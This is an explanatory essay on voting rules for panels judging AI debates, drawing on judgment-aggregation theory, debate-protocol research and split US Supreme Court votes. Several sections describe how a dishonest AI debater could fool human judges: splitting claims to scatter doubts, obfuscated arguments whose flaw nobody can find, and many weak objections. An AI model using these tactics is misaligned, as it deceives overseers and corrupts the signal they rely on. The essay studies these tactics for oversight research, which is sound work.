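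A and B pass, so the premise-based rule accepts the root claim, while the conclusion-based rule rejects it. If every yes in the table becomes a no and every no a yes, both verdicts reverse. When the panel starts out unanimous, the two rules are equally hard to overturn. Either debater must change four votes, and 27 of the 126 possible sets of four changes work under each rule. The counts match because the premise-based rule requires two changed votes on each of two subclaims, the conclusion-based rule requires two changed votes from each of two judges, and the table has as many judges as subclaims.

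Many real arguments combine both patterns. Code might be safe to merge if it works and has either passed a security audit or runs in isolation. If the judges agree that it works and disagree only about the audit and the isolation, the critic has to do less persuading under the premise-based rule. If they agree that there was no audit, the code is safe only if it works and runs in isolation, and the critic has to do less persuading under the conclusion-based rule. A designer who fixes the voting rule in advance may not know which debater it will help.

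### Can a debater find the cheapest votes?

The amount of persuasion each rule requires would matter less if debaters could not work out which votes to change. Baumeister and colleagues showed that bribery and microbribery are both NP-complete for the premise-based rule when the briber wants the panel's judgments to match the briber's desired judgments on more propositions than before.

Bredereck and Luo later found that microbribery stays NP-hard even when every conclusion has the form "x or y" and the panel has only three judges. Their proof builds on the hard problem of finding a large group of points in a network that are all linked to one another. Each point becomes a premise, and each link becomes a conclusion that the panel accepts but the briber wants rejected. The panel rejects such a conclusion only if it rejects both premises, and each rejected premise also turns other conclusions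 against the briber. The gains outweigh the losses only if the rejected premises form a fully linked group of the right size.

A debater usually cares only about the verdict on one root claim, and so faces no such trade-offs. When every subclaim must hold, the debater can find the votes that take the least persuasion to change by sorting and adding the amounts in the table above. Baumeister and colleagues similarly find that microbribery is an easy problem when the briber wants one exact answer to every subclaim, as this proponent does.

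Even in the general version, the search is manageable when the budget is small. If the number of changes is fixed, the briber can try every combination in polynomial time. Bredereck and Luo give this reason for rejecting Baumeister and colleagues' statement that microbribery remains NP-complete in that case. For example, three judges and twenty subclaims give 60 votes, and there are about 50 million ways to choose six of them, which a computer can check quickly.

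Bredereck and Luo also dispute a proof in *Complexity of manipulation and bribery in judgment aggregation* (Baumeister, Erdélyi and colleagues, 2015) that microbribery is hard for panels of fixed size. The proof works only if the budget is smaller than the number of judges, but the budget grows with the problem while the panel does not. Bredereck and Luo give their own proof, for three judges, that microbribery is hard when the briber cares about only some of the propositions. They also show that it is easy for a panel of fixed size if the briber cares about all the propositions and every conclusion is an "or" of plain premises.

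If a debater has to win over whole judges, choosing which ones is harder under the premise-based rule than under the conclusion-based rule, at least on a big panel. *Strategic Behavior in Judgment Aggregation* (Baumeister, Rothe and Selker, 2017) closely connects this problem to lobbying in referendums. Suppose a building contractor wants a town to approve both a new hospital and a new bridge, and can bribe a limited number of citizens. Choosing citizens so that both projects get a majority is the same problem a proponent faces under the premise-based rule, and it is NP-hard when there can be any number of voters and projects. A panel of 11, however, contains only 2,048 possible groups of judges, so a proponent could try them all. Under the conclusion-based rule, the proponent only has to count how many more judges are needed.

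Bribery is even harder in theory under some more complicated voting rules. The Kemeny rule, for example, chooses the consistent judgment set that has the fewest total disagreements with the judges' ballots. De Haan (2016), in *Complexity Results for Manipulation, Bribery and Control of the Kemeny Procedure*, proved that under this rule, even checking whether a proposed bribe works can mean solving an NP-complete problem. *Complexity Results and Algorithms for Manipulation and Bribery in Judgment Aggregation* shows that the problem stays this hard even if the briber cares about only one claim, as a debater does. De Haan warns that these are worst-case results, and a debate with one root claim and a short list of subclaims is probably one of the easier cases.

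### How arguments differ from bribes

The whole panel hears an argument, whereas a bribe reaches only one person. If an objection to A convinces every judge, the panel rejects the root claim under both rules. The rules can produce different verdicts when an objection convinces only some of the judges.

Suppose all the subclaims are true and the critic raises one false objection to each. Each objection has a 20% chance of convincing each of three judges, independently of everything else. The critic's chances of defeating the true root claim are as follows.

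| False objections | Premise-based rule | Conclusion-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 30% |
| 4 | 36% | 63% |

This is the same arithmetic as for honest judges who are right about each subclaim 80% of the time. Many weak objections work better under the conclusion-based rule because a judge needs to believe only one of them, and it doesn't matter which.

The microbribery model also assumes that judges reach their view of the root claim through the subclaims, but the conclusion-based rule doesn't require this. A critic might give judges a vague sense that something is wrong with the code without convincing any of them that it fails or is insecure. The critic would then need even less persuasion to overturn the result under the conclusion-based rule.

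A proponent could take the same shortcut, for example by stressing the programmers' good reputation. If all three judges reject both subclaims, the proponent would then need to change only two votes on the root claim, compared with four votes on subclaims under the premise-based rule. The conclusion-based rule would no longer be safer against a lying proponent. To prevent this, the organisers could have judges vote only on the subclaims, then use the connection rule to work out each judge's verdict on the root claim and count those verdicts. The count would still be conclusion-based, but neither debater could win a judge's vote without changing that judge's mind about a subclaim.

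Recursive debate also reduces the number of opinions the proponent has to change if the critic must choose a subclaim before the judges have made up their minds, because the proponent then needs a majority only on that subclaim. When all three judges start out rejecting both subclaims, the proponent has to change two opinions instead of four. The critic still has to convince two judges of the same objection, as under the premise-based rule. The earlier argument that recursive debate matches the premise-based rule assumed that the judges' opinions were fixed, so it doesn't apply to persuasion after the critic has chosen.

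### Lying proponents and lying critics

If the root claim requires every subclaim to hold, a proponent lying in defense of a false root claim never finds the conclusion-based rule easier to beat than the premise-based rule, but sometimes finds them equally hard. Suppose subclaim A is true, subclaim B is false, and all three judges see this. Under either rule, the proponent needs to persuade two judges to accept B, and it doesn't matter which two.

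The rules differ if one judge also wrongly rejects A. Under the premise-based rule, the proponent can still use that judge's vote on B, because the other two judges are enough to pass A. Under the conclusion-based rule, that vote helps only if the judge also changes their mind about A. Suppose fooling this judge about B takes 1 unit of effort, while every other change takes 3. The proponent then needs 4 units under the premise-based rule and 6 under the conclusion-based rule.

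When a lying critic attacks a true root claim, the premise-based rule is at least as hard to beat as the conclusion-based rule, because the critic must persuade a majority of the judges of the same falsehood. This helps most in a long argument, where there is a lot to object to and judges are likely to have different doubts. It doesn't help if one subclaim is so technical that most of the panel would believe the same false objection to it.

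A designer doesn't know in advance which debater is lying, so they must decide which mistake is worse. If accepting a false claim is much worse, as when the verdict decides whether code goes into a product, the counts favour the conclusion-based rule, provided that the organisers work out each judge's verdict from the subclaims. If rejecting a true claim is much worse, as it may be when the verdicts are used to train AI systems, the counts favour the premise-based rule. When one true subclaim is enough to establish the root claim, both recommendations reverse.

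The designer can also directly change how many votes each debater must change. A larger panel makes lying harder for both debaters, since each needs a bigger majority. A higher threshold makes lying harder for the proponent but easier for the critic. If a subclaim needs *t* yes votes out of *n*, the proponent has to change *t* votes to pass a subclaim that everyone rejects, and the critic has to change *n* − *t* + 1 to defeat one that everyone accepts. These always add up to *n* + 1, so any votes added to the proponent's requirement are subtracted from the critic's. On a panel of five that votes on two subclaims and requires four yes votes for each, a proponent who starts from unanimous rejection needs eight changes, compared with six under an ordinary conclusion-based vote, but a critic who starts from unanimous acceptance needs only two instead of three.

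## What can a debater gain by choosing how the claim is broken up?

So far, the debaters have worked from a fixed list of subclaims. Courts work in roughly this way because the law sets the questions, and neither side in Kornhauser and Sager's contract case could replace them. In an AI debate, the proponent usually writes the subclaims, and under the premise-based rule the choice of subclaims can determine who wins.

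### The same five judges, two breakdowns

Suppose five judges hear a debate about whether a piece of code is safe to merge. They all think it works, and judges 1 and 2 also think it is secure. Judge 3 suspects a security hole in the login page, judge 4 in the file uploads and judge 5 in the payment system. Each of these three thinks the other two parts are fine, and no other part of the code could open a hole. The proponent first offers two subclaims.

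| | The code works | The code is secure | Root claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 3 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 4 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 5 | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes, 5–0 | no, 2–3 | no, 2–3 |

Both rules reject the root claim. Now suppose the proponent had instead offered a separate security subclaim for each part.

| | The code works | Login is secure | Uploads are secure | Payments are secure | Root claim |
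|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 3 | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Judge 4 | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Judge 5 | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes, 5–0 | yes, 4–1 | yes, 4–1 | yes, 4–1 | no, 2–3 |

Every subclaim passes, so the premise-based rule accepts the root claim. The judges' opinions have not changed, and the two breakdowns are logically equivalent. The conclusion-based rule rejects the root claim by three votes to two under both breakdowns.

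When every subclaim must hold, splitting a subclaim into parts never hurts the proponent under the premise-based rule, because a majority that accepts the whole also accepts each part. For the same reason, merging subclaims never hurts the critic. If the critic could merge them all, the judges would vote only on the root claim, as they do under the conclusion-based rule. When one true subclaim is enough, the proponent gains from merging subclaims and the critic gains from splitting them.

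The proponent doesn't need many subclaims. Suppose each judge who rejects the root claim has only one doubt, and no majority shares the same doubt. If the panel has an odd number of judges, three well-chosen subclaims are then always enough to get the root claim accepted, even if every judge rejects it. A subclaim still passes when just under half the judges doubt it, so the proponent can divide all the judges' doubts among three subclaims without losing the vote on any of them.

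### Dividing judges who share a doubt

A proponent who can introduce a new topic may succeed even when most judges share a doubt. Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, imagines a central bank board whose chair wants it to conclude that prices will rise. Most members disagree, so the chair drops that question and asks instead whether the economy will grow, and whether prices will rise if it does.

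| | Will the economy grow? | If it grows, will prices rise? | Will prices rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Member 2 | no | yes | no |
| Member 3 | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes, 2–1 | yes, 2–1 | no, 1–2 |

Members 2 and 3 agree that prices won't rise, but they disagree about growth, so each rejects a different premise. The board accepts both premises, which together imply that prices will rise.

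On a panel of five that votes on the subclaims, a proponent with a single supporter could get a claim X passed even though the other four judges reject it. The proponent looks for a statement G that the supporter accepts and that divides the other four evenly. G passes by three votes to two. "If G, then X" also passes by three to two, with votes from the supporter and the two judges who reject G. This works only if judges count "if G, then X" as true whenever G is false. In ordinary speech, people expect G to have some bearing on X, so the proponent can't use just any statement that divides the panel.

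### Rules that ignore the breakdown

Dietrich asks which voting rules prevent the person who sets the agenda from reversing the panel's verdicts, and distinguishes three kinds of protection. The trade-offs in the last column assume that when all the judges share the same judgment set, the panel adopts it.

| Protection | Verdicts the agenda setter cannot reverse | What it requires | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
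| Basic | Those on propositions put to the vote | Independence, and rules for different agendas that fit together | A dictator, if the agenda is path-connected and has the further property described earlier |
| Full | Also those that merely follow from the panel's answers | Independence even for propositions that nobody votes on directly | A dictator, as soon as the panel votes on more than one question |
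| Focal | Those that every judge supports, stated or implied | The panel always adopts the complete judgment set of one of its judges, though not always the same judge | No dictator by itself, but one for almost every agenda if combined with basic protection |

The exceptions in the last row are agendas with at most two questions and agendas whose questions form a scale, such as whether prices will rise by at most 2%, at most 3% and so on.

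The premise-based rule offers none of these protections in a debate. It lacks even focal protection, because it can accept a root claim that every judge rejects, as in the longer pay-rise example.

The conclusion-based rule avoids the drawbacks of full protection because the panel votes on only one question. But its immunity to agenda manipulation depends on Dietrich's explicit assumption that judges' opinions don't change with the propositions they are asked about. If they do change, the agenda setter has further ways to manipulate the result.

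There is some reason to think that the way a debater breaks up the claim can mislead judges who vote on the final claim. In the physics debates that Barnes and colleagues ran between people, the dishonest debater often broke the problem down in the wrong way, then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer within that framework. Debates seemed to go worse when the honest debater could only attack this argument than when they had a constructive argument to present. These are the researchers' impressions, not measurements, but the judges were trying to pick the right overall answer, as judges do under the conclusion-based rule.

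### What the critic can do about a breakdown

Barnes and colleagues responded by giving both debaters the same powers. Both present their arguments at the same time, and each may object to the overall structure of the other's argument as well as to particular claims. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update*, from the same project, describes adding a "meta-debate" question to every argument. The question is which answer is better, given the questions and answers in that round. If true subclaims add up to a misleading argument, the honest debater can make this question the subject of the next round.

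These rights help when the subclaims don't establish the root claim, for example because the proponent left out an administration page where the code might also be insecure. They help less against the second breakdown above, which leaves nothing out. If judges take the accepted subclaims as given when they answer the meta-debate question, the proponent wins, because those subclaims imply the root claim. If they answer from their own beliefs, judges 3, 4 and 5 side with the critic, and the panel is in effect using the conclusion-based rule.

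The critic might instead propose a rival breakdown, which doesn't need to have fewer subclaims. Cariani, Pauly and Snyder (2008), in *Decision framing in judgment aggregation*, adapt an example from 1991, when the German parliament debated moving from Bonn to Berlin. In their version, a committee of three decides whether both the parliament and the government should move.

| | Should parliament move? | Should the government move? | Should they be in the same city? | Should both move? |
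|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Member 2 | yes | no | no | no |
| Member 3 | no | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes, 2–1 | yes, 2–1 | no, 1–2 | no, 1–2 |

If the committee votes on the first two questions, both institutions move. If it votes on the first and third, parliament moves but the two should be in different cities, so the government stays. Voting on the second and third also rules out moving both. Any two of the three questions are enough to decide the outcome, and no pair is the obvious choice.

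Someone then has to choose between the breakdowns. Cariani and colleagues point out that a group may be unable to agree on one, and that it may be unclear what a debate over the choice would be about. If the panel votes on the choice, judges who can foresee the results and care only about the root claim will pick the breakdown that gives the verdict they want. The majority on the root claim then gets its way, as under the conclusion-based rule.

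A voting rule could also give the same result however the claim is broken up. Cariani and colleagues prove that if the panel has to decide every question, such a rule generally can't treat all judges alike, and judges can manipulate it unless one judge alone determines the result. If the panel may leave some questions undecided, such a rule can treat all judges alike.

A debate can also settle more in advance, as courts do. In the formal model of Li and colleagues, everyone agrees on the connection rule at the start, and the protocol can reject a breakdown if people would struggle to check that the subclaims settle the root claim. This should keep out many misleading breakdowns, but not the second one above, because its link to the root claim is easy to see.

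### One careful judge and twenty subclaims

A long list of subclaims can cause trouble even when the judges agree. The philosopher David Makinson described a similar problem, the preface paradox, in 1965. An author who has checked every statement in a book may still write in the preface that it surely contains mistakes. The author has good reason to believe each statement, and also good reason to believe that at least one is false.

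Suppose a judge is 95% sure of each of twenty statistically independent subclaims. The probability that all twenty are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A judge who votes for whatever seems more likely than not will accept every subclaim and reject the root claim. Fourteen subclaims are enough to bring the probability below one half, or 69 if the judge is 99% sure of each.

Judgment aggregation theory assumes that each judge accepts whatever follows from the claims that judge accepts, so a judge who accepts all twenty subclaims must also accept the root claim. Cariani and colleagues call this an idealisation and note that its wide use doesn't necessarily mean researchers believe it.

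Adding judges doesn't help, because the two rules can disagree here even when all the judges have exactly the same opinions. In the earlier calculation with judges who were right 80% of the time, the rules disagreed because different judges made different mistakes. Here, a panel of any size could unanimously accept each subclaim and unanimously reject the root claim. The premise-based rule would then accept a claim that every judge thinks is probably false.

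The conclusion-based rule gives the better answer, but only if judges vote on the root claim directly. To stop debaters from winning votes through vague impressions, organisers could work out each judge's root verdict from that judge's subclaim votes, as suggested earlier. But a judge's twenty yes votes would then count as a yes to the root claim, even though the same judge would have voted no on it directly. This safeguard becomes less reliable as the number of subclaims grows.

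Asking for a confidence level on each subclaim wouldn't fully solve the problem either. With twenty subclaims at 95%, the root claim could be anything from 95% likely, if the errors always occur together, to certainly false, if they never do. The judge also has to consider how the subclaims are related.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A dishonest debater can create this situation on purpose. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, which they had found in debates between people. An obfuscated argument is so large that neither debater can locate its flaw, even though both know the conclusion is wrong. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, such arguments were possible for every physics question they had studied.

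To build one, the dishonest debater picks a statement that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. They argue that the statement is true and that it supports their answer, then defend the statement in the same way. After many repetitions, they are either defending something true or have collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

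Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a published product of two large primes that is extremely hard to factor. The dishonest debater says that the number has no prime factors, and breaks this into the subclaims that it has none below some number X and none above X. The honest debater can use a quick test to show that factors exist. But anyone who could reliably say which subclaim is false, here and in the rounds that follow, could factor the number.

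The honest debater can present a proof that the test works, but the dishonest debater can reply that one of its steps must be wrong, without saying which. Barnes and Christiano think a judge might see the difference in this example. It was much harder to see in the physics debates, because the honest arguments also depended on many steps. Two of them had about 30 steps each with less than half of the argument written out. To side with the honest debater on a single step, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of it, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. The arithmetic above requires about the same confidence, since each of twenty independent subclaims must be 99.7% likely for the root claim to be 95% likely.

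Neither voting rule helps a panel tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones. The choice of rule only affects which kind of mistake the panel makes. A panel that votes on individual steps will tend to accept both kinds of argument, because almost every step it checks is correct. If it 
votes on the root claim instead and distrusts long arguments, it will tend to reject both.

### Probabilities instead of verdicts

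In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate to solve this problem. The critic, now called the estimator, no longer has to find the false subclaim.

1. The proponent, or prover, breaks the claim into subclaims.
2. The critic estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. The proponent chooses one subclaim to debate further, and says whether the critic's estimate for it is too high or too low.
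4. The proponent breaks that subclaim up in turn, and the critic gives new estimates. If these imply a different probability for the chosen subclaim, the proponent gains in proportion to the difference, or loses if they named the wrong direction.
5. In the last round, the protocol compares the critic's estimate with a human judgment.

Suppose one of twenty subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. The critic gives each a 5% chance of being false. The proponent will probably choose a true one, so the critic's estimate is wrong by only five percentage points. If the proponent hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to a quarter of a percentage point. The proponent therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

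An honest proponent could lose in the same way, because the critic can raise small doubts about every part of a true argument. The proof that honest proponents win therefore requires the breakdown to be stable. A breakdown is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the root claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε.

| Root claim | ρ |
|---|---|
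| Most papers support the claim, and two-thirds of them do | 4 |
| Most papers support the claim, and 50 out of 99 do | 50 |
| All twenty subclaims are true, and they are | 20 |

The last value follows from the definition. If each of the 20 subclaims has a 5% chance of being wrong and no two are ever wrong together, the chance that one of them is wrong is 20 × 5% = 100%, so the root claim is certain to be wrong.

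The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of levels in the argument. With three levels, that is about 64 debates when ρ is 4 and 8,000 when ρ is 20. If each claim splits into twenty subclaims, a three-level tree also has 8,000 claims at the bottom, so the protocol saves nothing over checking them all. It therefore helps least when every subclaim must hold, as in the code example.

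Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the critic can still beat false claims on average when a breakdown is unstable. But a true claim can lose if its proponent knows only unstable ways to argue for it. The critic's work also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims, because the critic has to give a probability for every combination of answers, and twenty subclaims have about a million combinations. The researchers have since corrected an error in the main theorem's definition of stability.

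In the October 2026 protocol of Li and colleagues, the critic again picks a subclaim, but can also win outright by showing that the breakdown is too sensitive to small errors. A proponent who relies on 50 papers out of 99 would lose this way. The protocol's guarantee holds for each question, not just on average.

When every subclaim must hold, the sensitivity limit restricts how many subclaims the proponent can use at once, but the proponent can still spread the judges' doubts across subclaims by splitting the claim in stages. Even with a limit of two, the proponent could first separate "the code works" from "the code is secure", then login from the other two parts, and finally uploads from payments. The panel would still accept every claim that isn't split further.

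### A first test with trained models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover-estimator debate on questions about long passages of text. They used small Llama models, mainly one with a billion parameters but also versions with three and eight billion. The estimator learned from the difference between its probabilities and the correct answers, while the prover was trained by reinforcement learning to expose the estimator's errors.

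Neither model learned its role. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the quality of its probabilities fluctuated without steadily improving. The prover barely changed during training, and its average reward was mostly negative. Its subclaims often had little to do with the claims they were meant to support.

Guan and Hou don't think this refutes the protocol. They argue that the cause is structural, because incentives that work in theory may not give a model anything it can learn from. But they also list small models, short debates and noisy rewards as likely causes, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. They also didn't construct arguments with hidden flaws, so the experiment doesn't show whether the protocol prevents obfuscation.

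### When several judges give the final answer

Guan and Hou decided whether the claims at the end of a debate were true by asking larger models several times and taking a majority vote. The theory doesn't cover this step because it models human judgment as a single source of answers. If a panel of five votes three to two and reports only a yes, a critic who estimated 60% is wrong by 40 points, even though the estimate matched the panel's split exactly. A different panel might also have answered no. The organisers could report the share of yes votes or pool the judges' own probabilities, but the proofs would need to be extended to cover either method. The proofs also don't show that debaters benefit from being honest when the panel's majorities on the subclaims conflict with its majority on the root claim.

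However, the definition of stability gives a condition under which that conflict cannot occur. Suppose at most a share ε of the judges disagree with the majority on each subclaim. A randomly chosen judge then differs from the majority on any given subclaim with probability at most ε. If the breakdown is ρ-stable when we take the majority's answers as correct, at most a share ρ × ε of the judges can reach the opposite root verdict from the one those answers imply. The two voting rules therefore agree whenever ρ × ε is less than one half.

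When the final claim requires all four subclaims to hold and all four pass, ρ is 4, so the rules agree if fewer than one judge in eight dissents on each subclaim. In the second breakdown above, one judge in five dissents on each of three subclaims, which is enough to split the rules. The condition applies only to judges whose root verdicts follow from their answers on the subclaims, so it does not protect against the preface paradox.

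## How have courts and other human groups handled split votes?

Appeal judges faced split profiles long before anyone studied them, and they vote after hearing trained advocates argue each side. Legal scholars call the premise-based rule "issue voting", because the judges vote on each legal issue, and the conclusion-based rule "outcome voting", because they vote only on who should win.

American appeal judges traditionally vote on outcomes. But *A context-sensitive voting protocol paradigm for multimember courts* (Nash, 2003) points out that they sometimes vote on issues instead, usually without acknowledging that they had a choice, and that judges in the same case sometimes use different methods.

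Scholars had already found roughly twenty splits in the history of the US Supreme Court by 2010. That year, in *The Precedent-Based Voting Paradox*, Cohen listed eleven that he thought they had missed or misclassified. Friedman and Weymark checked nineteen cases from 2010 to 2018 in which no opinion had majority support, and found one other probable example (*Precedent-Based Judgment Aggregation in the U.S. Supreme Court*, 2021). The true number may be higher. A judge who thinks a plaintiff fails on one issue doesn't need to give a view on the others, so the published opinions can hide a split.

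### Two Supreme Court cases

In *National Mutual Insurance Co. v. Tidewater Transfer Co., Inc.* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court considered who may sue in federal court. The Constitution lets federal courts hear disputes between citizens of different states, but the Court had held in *Hepburn v. Ellzey* (1805) that the District of Columbia is not a state for this purpose. In 1940 Congress passed a law letting the District's citizens bring such suits, and a District company then sued a Virginia company. The law was valid if *Hepburn* was wrong, or if Congress could pass it even if *Hepburn* stood. Cohen sets out the votes.

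| Justices | Should the Court overrule *Hepburn*? | Could Congress pass the law even if *Hepburn* stands? | Is the law valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson, Black, Burton | no | yes | yes |
| Rutledge, Murphy | yes | no | yes |
| Vinson, Douglas, Frankfurter, Reed | no | no | no |
| Majority | no, 2–7 | no, 3–6 | yes, 5–4 |

The Court upheld the law, although a majority rejected each argument for it. Pettit's time clock example has the same structure, in which one good reason is enough to support the conclusion.

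*Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991) went the other way. An Arizona court had convicted Oreste Fulminante of murder and sentenced him to death after hearing a confession that he said was coerced. The Supreme Court had to decide whether the confession was coerced, whether a conviction can stand if using a coerced confession was a harmless error, and whether the error was harmless in this case. The table is based on the U.S. Supreme Court report's list of which justices joined which parts of the opinions.

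| Justices | Coerced? | Can a harmless error be excused? | Was this error harmless? | New trial, on their own views? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, Marshall, Blackmun, Stevens | yes | no | no | yes |
| Scalia | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Kennedy | no | yes | no | no |
| Rehnquist, O'Connor | no | yes | yes | no |
| Souter | no | yes | joined neither side | no |
| Majority | yes, 5–4 | yes, 5–4 | no, 3–5 | no, 4–5 |

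Justice Kennedy's choice of voting method decided a capital case before the U.S. Supreme Court. If every justice had voted on the outcome based on their own views, the conviction would have stood by five votes to four. Kennedy didn't think the confession was coerced, but he accepted the majority's finding that it was. He also thought that admitting it was not a harmless error, so he voted for a new trial, and the Court upheld the Arizona Supreme Court's order for one.

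### A judge who explained the switch

Judges seldom defend such a choice in public. One exception is *Hanover 3201 Realty v. Village Supermarkets*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2015. A developer planning a supermarket accused the owner of a nearby competitor of filing baseless objections to its permits. The developer had to show that it had standing (the right to bring this kind of claim) and that the competitor's filings had no legal immunity.

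*Wild voting paradox case in the 3rd Circuit*, a Volokh Conspiracy blog post by law professor David Post, describes how the panel split. Judge Fuentes sided with the developer on both issues. Judge Ambro thought the developer had no standing, and Judge Greenberg thought the competitor was immune. Ambro would have ruled against the developer if deciding alone, but he considered himself bound by his colleagues' majority view that the developer had standing, so he voted for the developer, who won.

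Ambro argued that a court's reasons should support its judgment. He asked why courts should bother to give reasons if a panel could rule against the developer after majorities had agreed with the developer on both issues. He suggested issue voting for cases where each issue could have been appealed separately if the rules had allowed appeals before the case ended. Greenberg replied that federal appeal courts have long counted judges' views on the outcome, and that "two out of three is a majority".

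Fuentes and Greenberg each supported the method under which their own side won, while Ambro supported the one under which his view of the case lost.

### Arguments for each method

Post and the economist Steven Salop argued for issue voting in 1992. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, they thought outcome voting gives lower courts no guidance, produces incoherent precedents, and wastes the benefits of having judges decide together. Supporters also consider issue voting fairer to the parties, because a plaintiff who has persuaded a majority on every point can still lose under outcome voting.

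The legal scholar John Rogers wants courts to vote on outcomes in every case. Critics of issue voting object that judges can choose or divide the issues to get the result they want. Cohen adds that even a case that appears to have one issue usually also raises the question of whether to overrule the governing precedent. The judges could vote on that question separately, but the precedent rests on earlier ones, so they might end up reconsidering a whole area of law. A debate panel faces the same difficulty when a proponent can keep splitting subclaims.

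Kornhauser and Sager call their proposed vote on the method a "metavote". They suggest that judges first consider factors such as whether the result or the reasoning matters more in the case, whether the issues are independent, and how serious the consequences are.

Nash agrees that the choice should depend on context but finds this proposal incomplete. It gives some areas of law special treatment, and judges may disagree about the metavote as much as about the case. Nash's alternative treats all subject areas alike, uses clearer dividing lines, and includes a way to settle disagreements about which method applies.

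*Hanover* suggests that a metavote can fail in the same way as a panel's vote on how to break up a claim. By the time judges notice a split, they know which side each method favours, so if each chooses the method that helps their preferred side, outcome voting always wins. The metavote can only be useful if at least one judge is willing, as Ambro was, to choose a method that makes their preferred side lose.

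Pettit argues for premise-based voting in groups that have to justify their reasons. The forum post *Individual Rationality Needn’t Generalize to Rational Consensus* summarises a 2002 paper in which he identifies two kinds of group that need consistent collective views: bodies appointed by others to judge cases on their merits, such as awards panels, juries and expert committees, and political movements whose members may leave if the movement's positions are inconsistent. Pettit thinks consistent reasons matter enough in these groups to justify sometimes overruling most of the members.

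Readers of the post objected that no single majority is being inconsistent, since different people make up the majority on each premise. One added that two judges may agree in substance and differ only in where they place the problem. In a contract case, one judge might say the contract didn't forbid what the defendant did, and another that the defendant didn't do what the contract forbade. Issue voting treats this as a real disagreement and lets the plaintiff win. Debate judges could easily split this way over overlapping subclaims. For example, one might think a crash on unusual input means the code doesn't work, while another calls it a security hole.

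The liberal case for outcome voting is that people who disagree about reasons still have to act together. If they vote only on what to do, they don't need to persuade one another or even disclose their reasons. Mongin similarly argues that the method respects the judges' final views. This argument is strong when people are deciding how to run their own lives, but much weaker for a debate panel, whose members are supposed to find out whether a claim is true and have no personal stake that the voting method should respect. Pettit's argument applies better to a debate panel, but only where someone will use the panel's findings on the subclaims, for instance to decide what to fix in the code.

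### Which rule do people prefer?

Most people have no firm view on whether a group should vote on each criterion or on the final decision. Bonnefon, in *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?* (2007), asked 1,092 people how a committee of seven should decide whether to move an employee to a new job. The job had two criteria. Four members thought the employee met the first and four thought the employee met the second, but only two thought the employee met both. Each participant read one of four versions, in which the job was either coveted or unwanted and the criteria were either easy or hard to combine. The table gives the share who preferred separate votes on the criteria.

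| Criteria | Coveted job | Unwanted job |
|---|---|---|
| Young and trilingual | 50% | 35% |
| Young and very experienced in managing a team | 52% | 42% |

Participants liked separate votes more when those votes got the employee a good job rather than a bad one. They also liked them somewhat more when few candidates could meet both criteria, perhaps because they were willing to settle for less. Both effects were small. How simple participants found each procedure mattered about ten times as much as the kind of job, and on average they found a single vote simpler.

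Bonnefon (2009), in *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox*, then tested whether the same person would switch rules when only the wording changed. In the first experiment, 260 people saw a table of seven experts' opinions on whether an employee was "competent" and "motivated". Again, four experts voted for each quality and two voted for both. After two short unrelated tasks, participants saw the same table with the words "incompetent" and "unmotivated". With the positive words, 61% gave the verdict that follows from separate votes, compared with 45% with the negative words.

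In the second experiment, 244 other people were asked whether the employee was competent *or* motivated. With the positive words, 57% gave the conclusion-based verdict, compared with 44% with the negative ones. Everyone saw the positive version first, so the order may have contributed to the difference.

In all four conditions, between 55% and 61% of people chose whichever verdict was kinder to the employee. Bonnefon suggests that people choose the procedure that avoids the mistake they consider worse, but could not tell whether they do so deliberately. Either way, someone who controls the wording may be able to influence which rule a group adopts. If a debate panel chose its rule after hearing the arguments, the debaters would have an incentive to describe the stakes in whatever way led to the rule they needed.

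A later review, *The Doctrinal Paradox, a New Challenge for Behavioral Psychologists* (Bonnefon, 2011), mentions that many people in pilot tests could not apply the premise-based rule correctly when asked to. It also describes older research in which juries that discussed the facts before the verdict seemed to work more carefully and were more satisfied. In mock-jury experiments, this was true even of members who disagreed with the result. The jury findings favour discussing a case issue by issue, which a group can do whether it votes on the issues or on the verdict.

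### Do advocates adapt to the voting method?

There is very little evidence on this. To exploit outcome voting, Cohen advises lawyers who argue that a precedent doesn't cover their case to also ask the Court to overrule it, even if most justices are certain to refuse. If four justices think the precedent doesn't apply and a fifth would overrule it, the lawyer wins even though a majority rejected each argument. A critic in AI debate has the same advantage under the conclusion-based rule.

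Lawyers don't seem to have been doing this much. In Cohen's eleven cases, some justices wanted to overrule a precedent, but the parties had directly urged them to in only four. In *Tidewater*, the brief only hinted at overruling. However, the count covers only cases that ended in a split, so it doesn't show how often lawyers tried the tactic and failed. Nearly all American appeal courts count votes on the outcome, so there is also no obvious group of issue-voting courts to compare them with.

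Lawyers also have reasons to leave out weak arguments. Courts limit the length of briefs and penalise frivolous arguments, and experienced advocates worry that weak points will distract judges from strong ones. An AI debater would have less reason to leave weak arguments out if its training rewarded every argument that won over one more judge.

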